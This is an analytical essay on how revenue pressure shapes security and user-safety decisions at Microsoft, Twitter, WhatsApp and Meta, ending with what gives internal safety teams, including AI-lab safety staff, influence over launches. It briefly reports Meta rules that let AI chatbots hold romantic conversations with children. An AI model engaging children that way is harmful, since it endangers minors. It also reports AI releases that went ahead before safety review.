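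For organisations that already exceed the minimum, the main drawback of compliance is the time it takes. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a 2018 tax-data audit. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had assigned 10% of its staff to compliance alone. A payment-card assessor told the researchers that companies often put off fixing known weaknesses, then assign one or two people to the job for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The inspection makes a company less safe for most of the year if those people would otherwise have fixed the weaknesses when they found them, but the company is better off with it if nobody would have fixed them at all.

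## Security at Microsoft, Twitter and WhatsApp under commercial pressure

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They got in through a Microsoft cloud service that had passed the US government's own security assessment. Federal orders also placed Twitter and WhatsApp under formal security programmes, and a former security employee of each has accused the company of failing to follow them. The evidence on Microsoft is much stronger, because a government panel investigated the break-in with the company's cooperation.

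### The stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. When someone signs in to the company's email service, its identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can make passes for other people's accounts. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021.

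Microsoft changed its consumer keys by hand and infrequently, and stopped changing them after one change led to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had automated the process for business accounts but not for consumer ones, and it had no alert for aging keys. A consumer key still should not have opened a government mailbox, but Microsoft had started listing both kinds of key in one place, at customers' request, without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. The hackers could therefore get into almost any account on the service, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

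The State Department detected the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online before Microsoft did. Its staff had written their own alert using a log that came only with a more expensive licence, so customers with cheaper licences couldn't have done the same. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for such logs.

If Microsoft had kept changing the keys, automated the changes or set up an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. Google already changed keys automatically where it could, and kept records of the tokens it issued so it could recognise forgeries.

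When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. In September 2023 it said in a blog post that the hackers had probably found it in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence that the key had been in any such file. It told the Board this in November but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had called the errors immaterial. The Board disagreed, because customers who thought the company had found and closed the hole could not judge their own risk.

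The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. The Board had less direct evidence about motives. Managers could have stopped changing keys without thinking about profit, because customers notice an outage within minutes but an old key may never cause any trouble. This looks like the gradual drift Rasmussen described. Still, the Board was worried enough about competition for engineers' time to suggest that Microsoft delay new features until it had substantially improved security.

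### A known flaw and a Pentagon contract

The commercial motive is more explicit in an account that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published in June 2024. Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, had found a weakness in one of the company's products, which let people sign in once and then use almost every program they needed at work. An intruder who had already broken into a customer's own servers could copy a key from this product, use it to forge sign-in tokens and enter the customer's cloud accounts almost without trace.

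Harris reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that decides which flaws the company needs to fix. The centre declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's servers. In its view, breaking into those servers crossed a "security boundary", but moving from them to the cloud did not. According to former employees, the term had no formal definition at the time.

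Harris then asked the managers of the sign-in product to tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By Harris's account, a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, objected that a warning would alert hackers, could annoy the federal government just as Microsoft was seeking a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract, and could weaken an advantage over a rival, Okta. Another objection was based on a federal security rule that required employees to sign in with smart cards, which would not have worked for the cloud with the feature off.

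Outside researchers published the technique in 2017, and Harris left in August 2020. Later that year it emerged that Russian hackers had used the technique in the SolarWinds attack, and Microsoft advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining about the decision at the time, and a New York police official confirmed that Harris had warned his department. But the alleged remarks about the contract come from Harris's memory, and he now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike. Morowczynski did not return ProPublica's calls. Microsoft did not dispute the account, but said it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. A researcher at CyberArk, the firm that published the attack, gave some support to the claim of consensus, saying specialists from other companies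 had also been dismissive.

Other former employees supported Harris's account of incentives. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response centre, said people in Microsoft's cloud division were promoted for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs. Others said the centre had too few staff for the hundreds or thousands of reports it received each month.

### Escorts who could not judge the work

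The Defense Department allows only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle its sensitive data. Microsoft maintained its cloud with engineers around the world, including in China. In July 2025 ProPublica described how the company had used these engineers for nearly a decade while trying to meet the department's rule. A foreign engineer met an American "digital escort" on a video call and sent over the commands needed for a repair. The escort, who had a security clearance, pasted them into the government's system.

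Under federal guidance, anyone escorting maintenance workers who lack a security clearance should be technically qualified. But a contractor advertising for escorts, with pay from $18 an hour, made a clearance the main requirement and listed technical skills only as preferred. One escort said the team had no real way of telling whether a command was malicious. Matthew Erickson, an engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that escorts would not recognise a harmful program with an innocent name, though he thought the damage it could do was limited.

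Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with the government, said that defence officials had suggested hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly. He considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". A former employee said that Tom Keane, then head of the cloud platform, liked using escorts because it let the business grow, and that he and Crowley dismissed a security warning. Crowley did not recall that discussion, and Keane did not comment. Another former executive, Pradeep Nair, said that escorts helped Microsoft reach the market faster and that logs and other safeguards left little risk.

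Microsoft said that it had followed government requirements, that foreign staff had no direct access to customer data, and that it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. The plan said that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel" but did not mention that those people could be foreigners working in China, so an official could have read it carefully and still missed the main risk. Microsoft paid the outside assessor, Kratos, which denied that this influenced its work.

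Nobody has shown that an escorted engineer attacked a US system. ProPublica reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the programme was designed to comply with contracting rules but created an unacceptable risk. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the first article, and the Pentagon banned the practice in September. Dudley and Burke's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) reports that a law passed in December also banned it.

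### Too widely used to refuse

Another Microsoft product, GCC High, won federal approval even though the reviewers could not establish how secure it was. It is a set of cloud services for highly sensitive government data. In 2020 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the services encrypted data as it travelled. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the two sides were still arguing about the diagrams three years after the request, despite 480 hours of review.

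FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, then restarted it under a new director. The new team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, and found problems with basic tasks such as fixing known flaws promptly. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway in December 2024, largely because so many agencies already used it. The approval came with conditions and a warning to agencies. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, called the result "security theater".

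Microsoft replied that it had supplied comprehensive documents and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams. Much of the problem was that the reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure, so their findings do not prove that it is insecure. Agencies could use the product while the review continued, so every year of delay made it more disruptive to reject the product. Microsoft therefore had little commercial reason to hurry, whether or not it delayed on purpose.

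### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft (2023) announced the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve its security, five months before the Board's report came out. It expanded the initiative in *Security above all else* (2024), citing the Board's findings. In *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, the company's president, Smith (2024), accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

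From July 2024, Microsoft also based a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses on cybersecurity, according to GeekWire. ITPro reports that a board committee decides the result after hearing from an unnamed third party. Security became a core priority in every employee's review, though GeekWire notes that Microsoft did not say how much it would affect pay.

Under the earlier model, Microsoft raised the reward for safety, but not necessarily by much compared with the reward for growth. For the year to June 2024, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, most of it in shares. In its letter the next year, the pay committee praised his leadership in AI and listed security among the sources of long-term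 growth, according to Windows Central.

Some of Microsoft's work addresses the faults behind the 2023 break-in. In September 2024 the company said that it now stored its token-signing keys in protected hardware and changed them automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in methods cover 99.97% of its user-device combinations and that it has removed 1.4 million unused apps. If the company's figures are right, these measures would make attacks harder. Its figure of more than 99% of full-time staff completing mandatory training is much weaker evidence, for the reasons the San Diego hospital's experience showed. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reports an effort equivalent to 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, which is also much weaker evidence because it measures work rather than protection.

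Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, so if that number has not changed, ten are in none of these groups. Microsoft wrote that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited".

Outsiders have continued to find serious problems. CPO Magazine reports that a Chinese attack compromised about 400 organisations through a known flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. In April 2026 Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, found 90 critical and 141 important ones in SharePoint. ProPublica saw a recording of a May meeting in which a manager said engineers were in a "mad dash" to fix them. Most of the critical and important flaws that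 Mythos had found in several other popular products were still unpatched in mid-May.

In July Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a record, and said it had invested heavily in people and AI to deal with them. The record number does not show that security is getting worse, because a new tool is finding many old flaws, and other software makers face the same increase. The test of the new incentives is whether Microsoft keeps enough good engineers on this work when they could be building products. Outsiders cannot yet tell, because Microsoft does not disclose its staffing decisions.

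### Twitter and the Federal Trade Commission

Hackers twice took administrative control of Twitter in 2009. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that almost every employee had such control. Its 2011 order required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years for ten years. The order also barred the company, for 20 years, from misleading users about security and privacy.

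In July 2020 a group that included teenagers tricked Twitter employees over the phone and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. The company then hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security. It fired him in January 2022, and that summer he sent a long disclosure to the FTC and other authorities.

Zatko alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. By his account, about half the staff could get into sensitive live systems, and about half the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software. He also said that when the FTC asked whether Twitter deleted the data of users who left, the company answered that it deactivated their accounts, which is not the same as deleting their data. He accused executives, including the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, of letting the board's risk committee see misleadingly favourable material. He said that executives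 could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing the number of daily users.

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. Elon Musk cited the allegations while trying to abandon his purchase of the company, but completed the deal in October 2022 before a trial could test them.

Some related facts are better established. In May 2022, before Zatko's disclosure, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle a government complaint that it had broken the 2011 order. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then used them to target advertising. This is unusually clear evidence of a conflict between revenue and security, although Zatko described different failures. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent for Saudi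 Arabia, which had sought private information about its critics. The conviction supports Zatko's general concern about insiders but is not evidence for his figures.

The settlement brought a stricter order, which seems to have mattered under Musk. The FTC said in a February 2024 letter to Congress that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. Security employees instead had Twitter staff look up material for the writers, which protected users' private data. The order gave those employees a legal reason to resist Musk, though they might have done so without it.

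### The WhatsApp lawsuit

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, is also subject to an FTC order. The order followed a $5 billion settlement in 2019 and requires the company to limit access to stored user data to employees who need it for their work. Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, including contact details and internet addresses, and could copy it without leaving a record. WhatsApp encrypts the content of messages separately.

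Baig also alleged that attackers took over more than 100,000 accounts a day and that managers rejected his proposed fixes because user growth was their priority. If his figure is right, that is about 36 million takeovers a year on a service with some 3 billion users. A stolen account may still count as active, so a team judged by user numbers could have little reason to prevent the theft, which would fit his explanation but does not confirm it.

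He said he had raised the problems with senior managers, including Mark Zuckerberg, and that his performance reviews worsened after he first complained in 2022. Meta dismissed him in February 2025. The company said it did so for poor performance, that his claims distorted its security work, and that he had exaggerated his seniority. A later section covers Meta's record on user safety, but that record cannot settle this dispute about data access.

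The US Labor Department's workplace safety agency had already dismissed Baig's complaint of retaliation. In some circumstances, federal law lets an employee take such a case to a court, which considers the evidence afresh. No trial appears to have tested his allegations. Even a ruling on why Meta fired him might not establish how many engineers could see the data, because the law protects employees who reasonably believed they were reporting a violation, even if they were wrong.

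## User safety at Meta under revenue targets

No court has tested Baig's claims about WhatsApp, but there is much better evidence of how its owner, Meta, makes decisions about user safety. Former employees, journalists and lawyers have made thousands of pages of internal documents public. Meta, which also owns Facebook and Instagram, earns almost all of its revenue from advertising, so its staff can often calculate in advance what it will cost to ban suspicious advertisers, or to have teenagers see fewer ads because they spend less time on its apps.

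### A limit on fighting scams

Reuters articles from late 2025, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describe a cache of documents about fraudulent ads. According to the documents, Meta had projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

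Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated that they were at least 95% likely to be committing fraud, and charged other likely scammers more for their ads. If the estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and the policy let all 100 keep advertising. A 95% threshold makes sense only if losing one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. That might be reasonable if a ban were the only option, but Meta could also have asked suspicious advertisers to prove who they were.

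The higher prices were meant to make scams less profitable, but they also earned Meta more from each scam ad that still ran. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. For the first half of that year, the limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion in revenue, and revenue lost by mistakenly blocking legitimate ads counted towards it. The riskiest scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion every six months, so removing 4% of them would have reached the limit if no other ads had replaced them. Another advertiser often takes the empty slot, so the team could probably remove more. Meta aimed to reduce the share of its revenue from prohibited ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025.

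Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, although the manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails." He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop could mean that there were fewer scams or that users had given up on reporting them. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters sending messages.

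Meta's rules missed many scams. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. According to a presentation, the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets and jobs supposedly at large technology companies. Meta also gave repeat offenders a lot of leeway. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

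The clearest evidence that enforcement made a difference comes from China, whose businesses advertise on Meta's apps to people abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. One document linked the decision to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish large Chinese agencies whose accounts ran banned ads, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

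### The decision not to verify every advertiser

A fraudster banned by Meta can often return under another name, because buying most ads requires only a user account, which is easy to create. Checking every advertiser's identity would make this harder, and Google began phasing in such checks in 2020. Reuters found records of how Meta considered doing the same.

In 2022, Meta's staff calculated that seven in ten new advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Taiwan and Singapore later made advertiser verification compulsory, which gave Meta a chance to test it as a remedy. Scam ads there immediately fell by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported a 96% drop in investment scam ads, but the ministry had also built a system to scan ads and a website where the public could report them.

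In the tests, however, Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff concluded that verification would only move fraud elsewhere unless Meta applied it everywhere. The company could introduce verification in any country within six weeks, but doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue (about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels).

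In November 2024 staff suggested announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers, partly to strengthen Meta's position with lawmakers. They planned the announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it and then cancelled it. A document recorded that the leadership had changed its mind but included no explanation. Meta chose a "reactive only" approach, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. The multitask model predicts that a company will neglect this kind of safety work because it competes directly with growth.

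The documents do not prove that Meta made its decision on the basis of cost. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools, and that advertisers whom Meta considered verified now brought in 70% of its revenue. He also denied that the company acted only when forced. But Meta's staff had compared the alternatives in financial terms, and one document stated that revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

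In Taiwan, the same calculation had the opposite result. Regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and staff worked out that the total would exceed Meta's profits there, so the company rushed to comply.

### Removing the ads that regulators would find

Japanese officials had been judging Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its apps. Meta's staff identified the officials' likely search terms, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. According to one document, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the compulsory verification that Meta had feared, and the company began using the method in other countries.

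Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called this "regulatory theater". Stone replied that the practice was not misleading because the company was deleting the ads from its apps, not just from the search results. The deletions therefore gave users some protection. But Meta was removing scam ads most thoroughly where officials were likely to look, so officials' searches no longer reliably showed how many scams other users saw.

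### Research on teenagers

The Wall Street Journal published some of Meta's research on teenagers in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than made things worse. Some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. Surveys like these record what teenagers think causes their feelings, which may not be the real cause.

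Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the Senate in 2023 that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in a 2021 survey said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's public reports instead gave the share of all views that went to content that broke its rules. For bullying on Instagram in late 2021, that share was 5 or 6 views in every 10,000.

At this rate, a teenager who looks at 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week, would see one bullying post a week. The published figure also leaves out any unwanted advance that breaks no rule. Béjar repeated his criticism in court in 2026. According to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, he testified that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged publicly.

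Meta also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Stone said the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them might feel better simply for having stopped. The objection is fair, but a better experiment could have addressed it.

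In September 2025 two former researchers on Meta's virtual-reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children. Meta said the accusations relied on a few examples, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. After Haugen's disclosures, any such study could end up in a newspaper or a courtroom, which gave the company a reason to do fewer studies or word the results cautiously.

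### Private accounts and the seventeenth strike

In a brief that became public in November 2025, lawyers for school districts and other plaintiffs said that researchers had recommended in 2019 that Instagram make all teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not see their posts. According to the lawyers, Meta estimated that this would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day, while its growth staff calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Meta made private accounts the default for new users under 16 in 2021, but did not extend this to all teenagers until September 2024, as part of a package called Teen Accounts.

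The brief also quoted Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, who testified that when she joined in 2020, Meta suspended accounts for prostitution and sexual solicitation only at the 17th violation. Meta said that it now removes accounts immediately if it suspects human trafficking, and that the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes". The plaintiffs certainly chose passages that helped them, but the delay in making accounts private is public knowledge, and the estimates would explain it.

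### Do the teen tools work?

Béjar and researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested Instagram's protections in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), which they published with several campaign groups. They identified 53 safety tools and were able to test 47 of them, using accounts that posed as teenagers, parents and adults.

| Result | Tools | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
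| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as Meta described | 8 | 17% |

For example, a filter that should have blocked searches for content about eating disorders failed when the tester misspelled a word. Meta said the report misrepresented how its tools worked. It added that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

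Both could be true, because the researchers counted every tool equally, whether it protected millions of people or hardly anyone. Private accounts alone may do more good than a dozen filters. The results therefore cannot show how much harm the tools prevent together. Meta could show this by publishing the data behind its reply.

Even an effective safety tool protects only the people who turn it on. At the 2026 trial, the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that reminded teenagers to close the app, when very few of them used it.

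### Automating the risk reviews

The 2019 Federal Trade Commission order also requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions. An outside assessor checks Meta's privacy programme. In 2023 the commission said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in it.

In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing plans to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. Previously, specialist reviewers had to approve changes before launch. Under the plans, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and what to do about them, and then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues, but the documents also mentioned automating reviews of risks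 to young people.

The order requires a review but doesn't clearly say that a person must do it, so an automated review may satisfy its wording. The order concerns privacy, so Meta has much more freedom in how it reviews other dangers, such as bullying. The new process looks a lot like the form at the photo-sharing company. Zvika Krieger, a former director at Meta, told NPR that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

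Automation may still help if it frees specialists from reviewing thousands of trivial changes. Human approval didn't prevent one of Meta's worst recent mistakes, rules that allowed its AI chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, saying it was an error and inconsistent with its policies.

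### What Meta has spent and given up

Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, and that the company had spent around $5 billion on that work the previous year. That was a large sum, nearly 4% of revenue, though as argued earlier, spending is a poor measure of protection.

Meta has sometimes accepted a drop in use, which is better evidence in its favor. In early 2018 Zuckerberg announced that showing fewer viral videos, along with other changes, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. That is much more than a 0.15% guardrail would suggest, although time spent isn't the same as revenue and Meta expected people to value the remaining time more.

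Leaked documents are also a biased sample. A whistleblower is more likely to copy a memo in which managers chose revenue over safety than one in which an engineer fixed a problem without any argument. Some of the documents Reuters saw recorded managers congratulating staff on reducing scams. A company that never studied how its products hurt people would also have had little to leak. The documents are good evidence that Meta made particular decisions, but not good evidence of how often it chooses safety over revenue.

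### The 2026 trials and settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to one person who had sued Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. The trial in a much larger case began in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks to teenagers. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had sent the case to trial in June because the two sides disputed important facts. She also ruled that Meta had not met the parental notice and consent requirements of a federal children's privacy law, if that law applied.

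On 25 August the states questioned an Instagram design director about 2023 slides on how to respond to regulation. One read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He co-wrote the slides but said he didn't remember writing that one. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that the judge received a settlement at six the next morning and approved it later that day.

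Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, and also settles claims about the sharing of users' data with companies such as Cambridge Analytica. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate payment to Texas.

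The settlement's minimum, spread over ten years, averages about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that the four states at trial had been seeking roughly $200 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and it maintained in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (State attorneys general and Meta, 2026) that its actions had always been reasonable and lawful. The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether the states' accusations were true.

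*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists required changes to Meta's products that may matter more than the money. Users under 18 are limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from them, stop notifications during school hours, and respond to 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. Teenagers could ignore "Take a Break", but these restrictions apply unless someone removes them.

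An independent auditor and the states will assess both whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work, and the auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Outside testers will check the age-detection system every year. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways round the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months from late August to make the changes, so it is too early to judge their effect.

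A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. The deal partly addresses this by making some of the money depend on competitors. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta will pay about 30% of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount as that share. The daily limit would then fall to one hour, and the night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Neither competitor was a party to the case, and Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely they were to agree. Hundreds of school districts and individuals still have claims against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in her court, with the next trial due in February 2027.

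## What gives internal safety teams influence

Lawyers suing Meta say its researchers recommended private accounts for all teenagers in 2019. The company introduced them five years later. A safety team has influence when it changes what the company does, which depends partly on how persuasive its members are. It also depends on arrangements that outsiders can ask about: whether the team can stop a launch or only advise against it, who it reports to, what resources and information it gets, when it joins a project, and what happens to members who object.

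### Stopping a launch or advising against it

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about control over the most advanced AI systems, examines who inside a company can stop a system's training or release, rather than only recommend a stop or request a delay. It gives the example of a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the countdown without the objector having to win an argument first.

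An approval step before launch works only if people who know about a danger can tell those making the decision. In 1986, NASA polled its stations for a "go" or "no-go" before launching Challenger, but the officials who made the final decision had never heard about the engineers' objections.

People who want to launch a product may also bypass safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. After first denying this, Microsoft confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024 and said the board had later approved the model.

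Advice can be almost as strong as a veto if ignoring it has serious consequences. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that companies name the person or body accountable for releasing a system despite a serious warning. An executive who has to sign such a decision and send the board the reasons can't later claim that nobody raised the problem. A veto can be weaker than it looks, because a safety chief who uses it often may soon lose the job. Many teams have powers between advice and a veto, like the Meta staff who, according to internal documents, could block suspicious advertisers only within a revenue limit.

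### Bosses, resources and timing

A safety chief who reports to the head of product has to ask that person to delay their own launch. Reporting to the chief executive or a board committee reduces this conflict, but rank alone doesn't remove it. Peiter Zatko, a senior executive at Twitter, accused his colleagues of letting the board's risk committee see misleadingly favourable material. A safety team that sits far from the engineers may also hear about a feature only after they have finished it.

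The resources a safety team needs are usually staff, but AI safety researchers also need computing power because studying how a large model behaves requires running it many times. The same chips could train the next model or serve paying customers, so safety experiments compete with the company's growth.

Information can be scarce even at the top of a company. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Safety teams lower down depend on engineers who volunteer what they know, or on forms like the photo-sharing company's.

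The later an objection comes, the harder it is to accept. An engineer might need a few days to change who can start a video call at the design stage, but making the same change the night before launch could mean cancelling an event. In 2024, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

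Employees who object also need some confidence that they will not suffer for it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. After Vox reported on the agreements, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. Whistleblower laws protect only some kinds of disclosure.

### Studies of safety and ethics staff

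Companies employed people to prevent workplace accidents long before they had AI safety teams. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed them for more than 240 hours. The professionals mostly did administrative, demonstrated and social safety work, and had trouble getting the company to make physical changes. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, those objectives came first.

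Twelve safety professionals can't represent the whole profession, and some of them may have reduced risks indirectly by changing a manager's mind. But Provan and colleagues also found that they were closely aligned with line management. Good relations with managers had apparently done more to win the safety staff over to the managers' goals than to win the managers over to theirs.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found something similar at technology companies in *Owning Ethics* (2019). They interviewed "ethics owners", employees responsible for dealing with the ethical problems of their companies' products. These employees worked with colleagues who believed that talented engineers could judge ethical questions for themselves, that technology could fix most problems, and that a company could do only what the market allowed. New tools, checklists, and changes that might also make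 money were therefore the easiest proposals to get approved. A proposal to give up a profitable feature, with no technical substitute, would have met much more resistance.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations about what helped or hindered responsible AI work. Many described companies that acted only after pressure from the press or regulators, and performance measures that gave employees no credit for preventing harm. Several of the interviewees' hopes for the future amounted to joining projects earlier and having clearer responsibility for the results.

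*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Smart and colleagues, 2023) is a qualitative study that focuses on the personal risks faced by technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Their companies prioritised launch dates, ethical harm was hard to express in the metrics that decided bonuses, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They had little formal authority, so they had to win support one colleague at a time. Ali and colleagues conclude that workers, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, took great personal risks when they raised problems.

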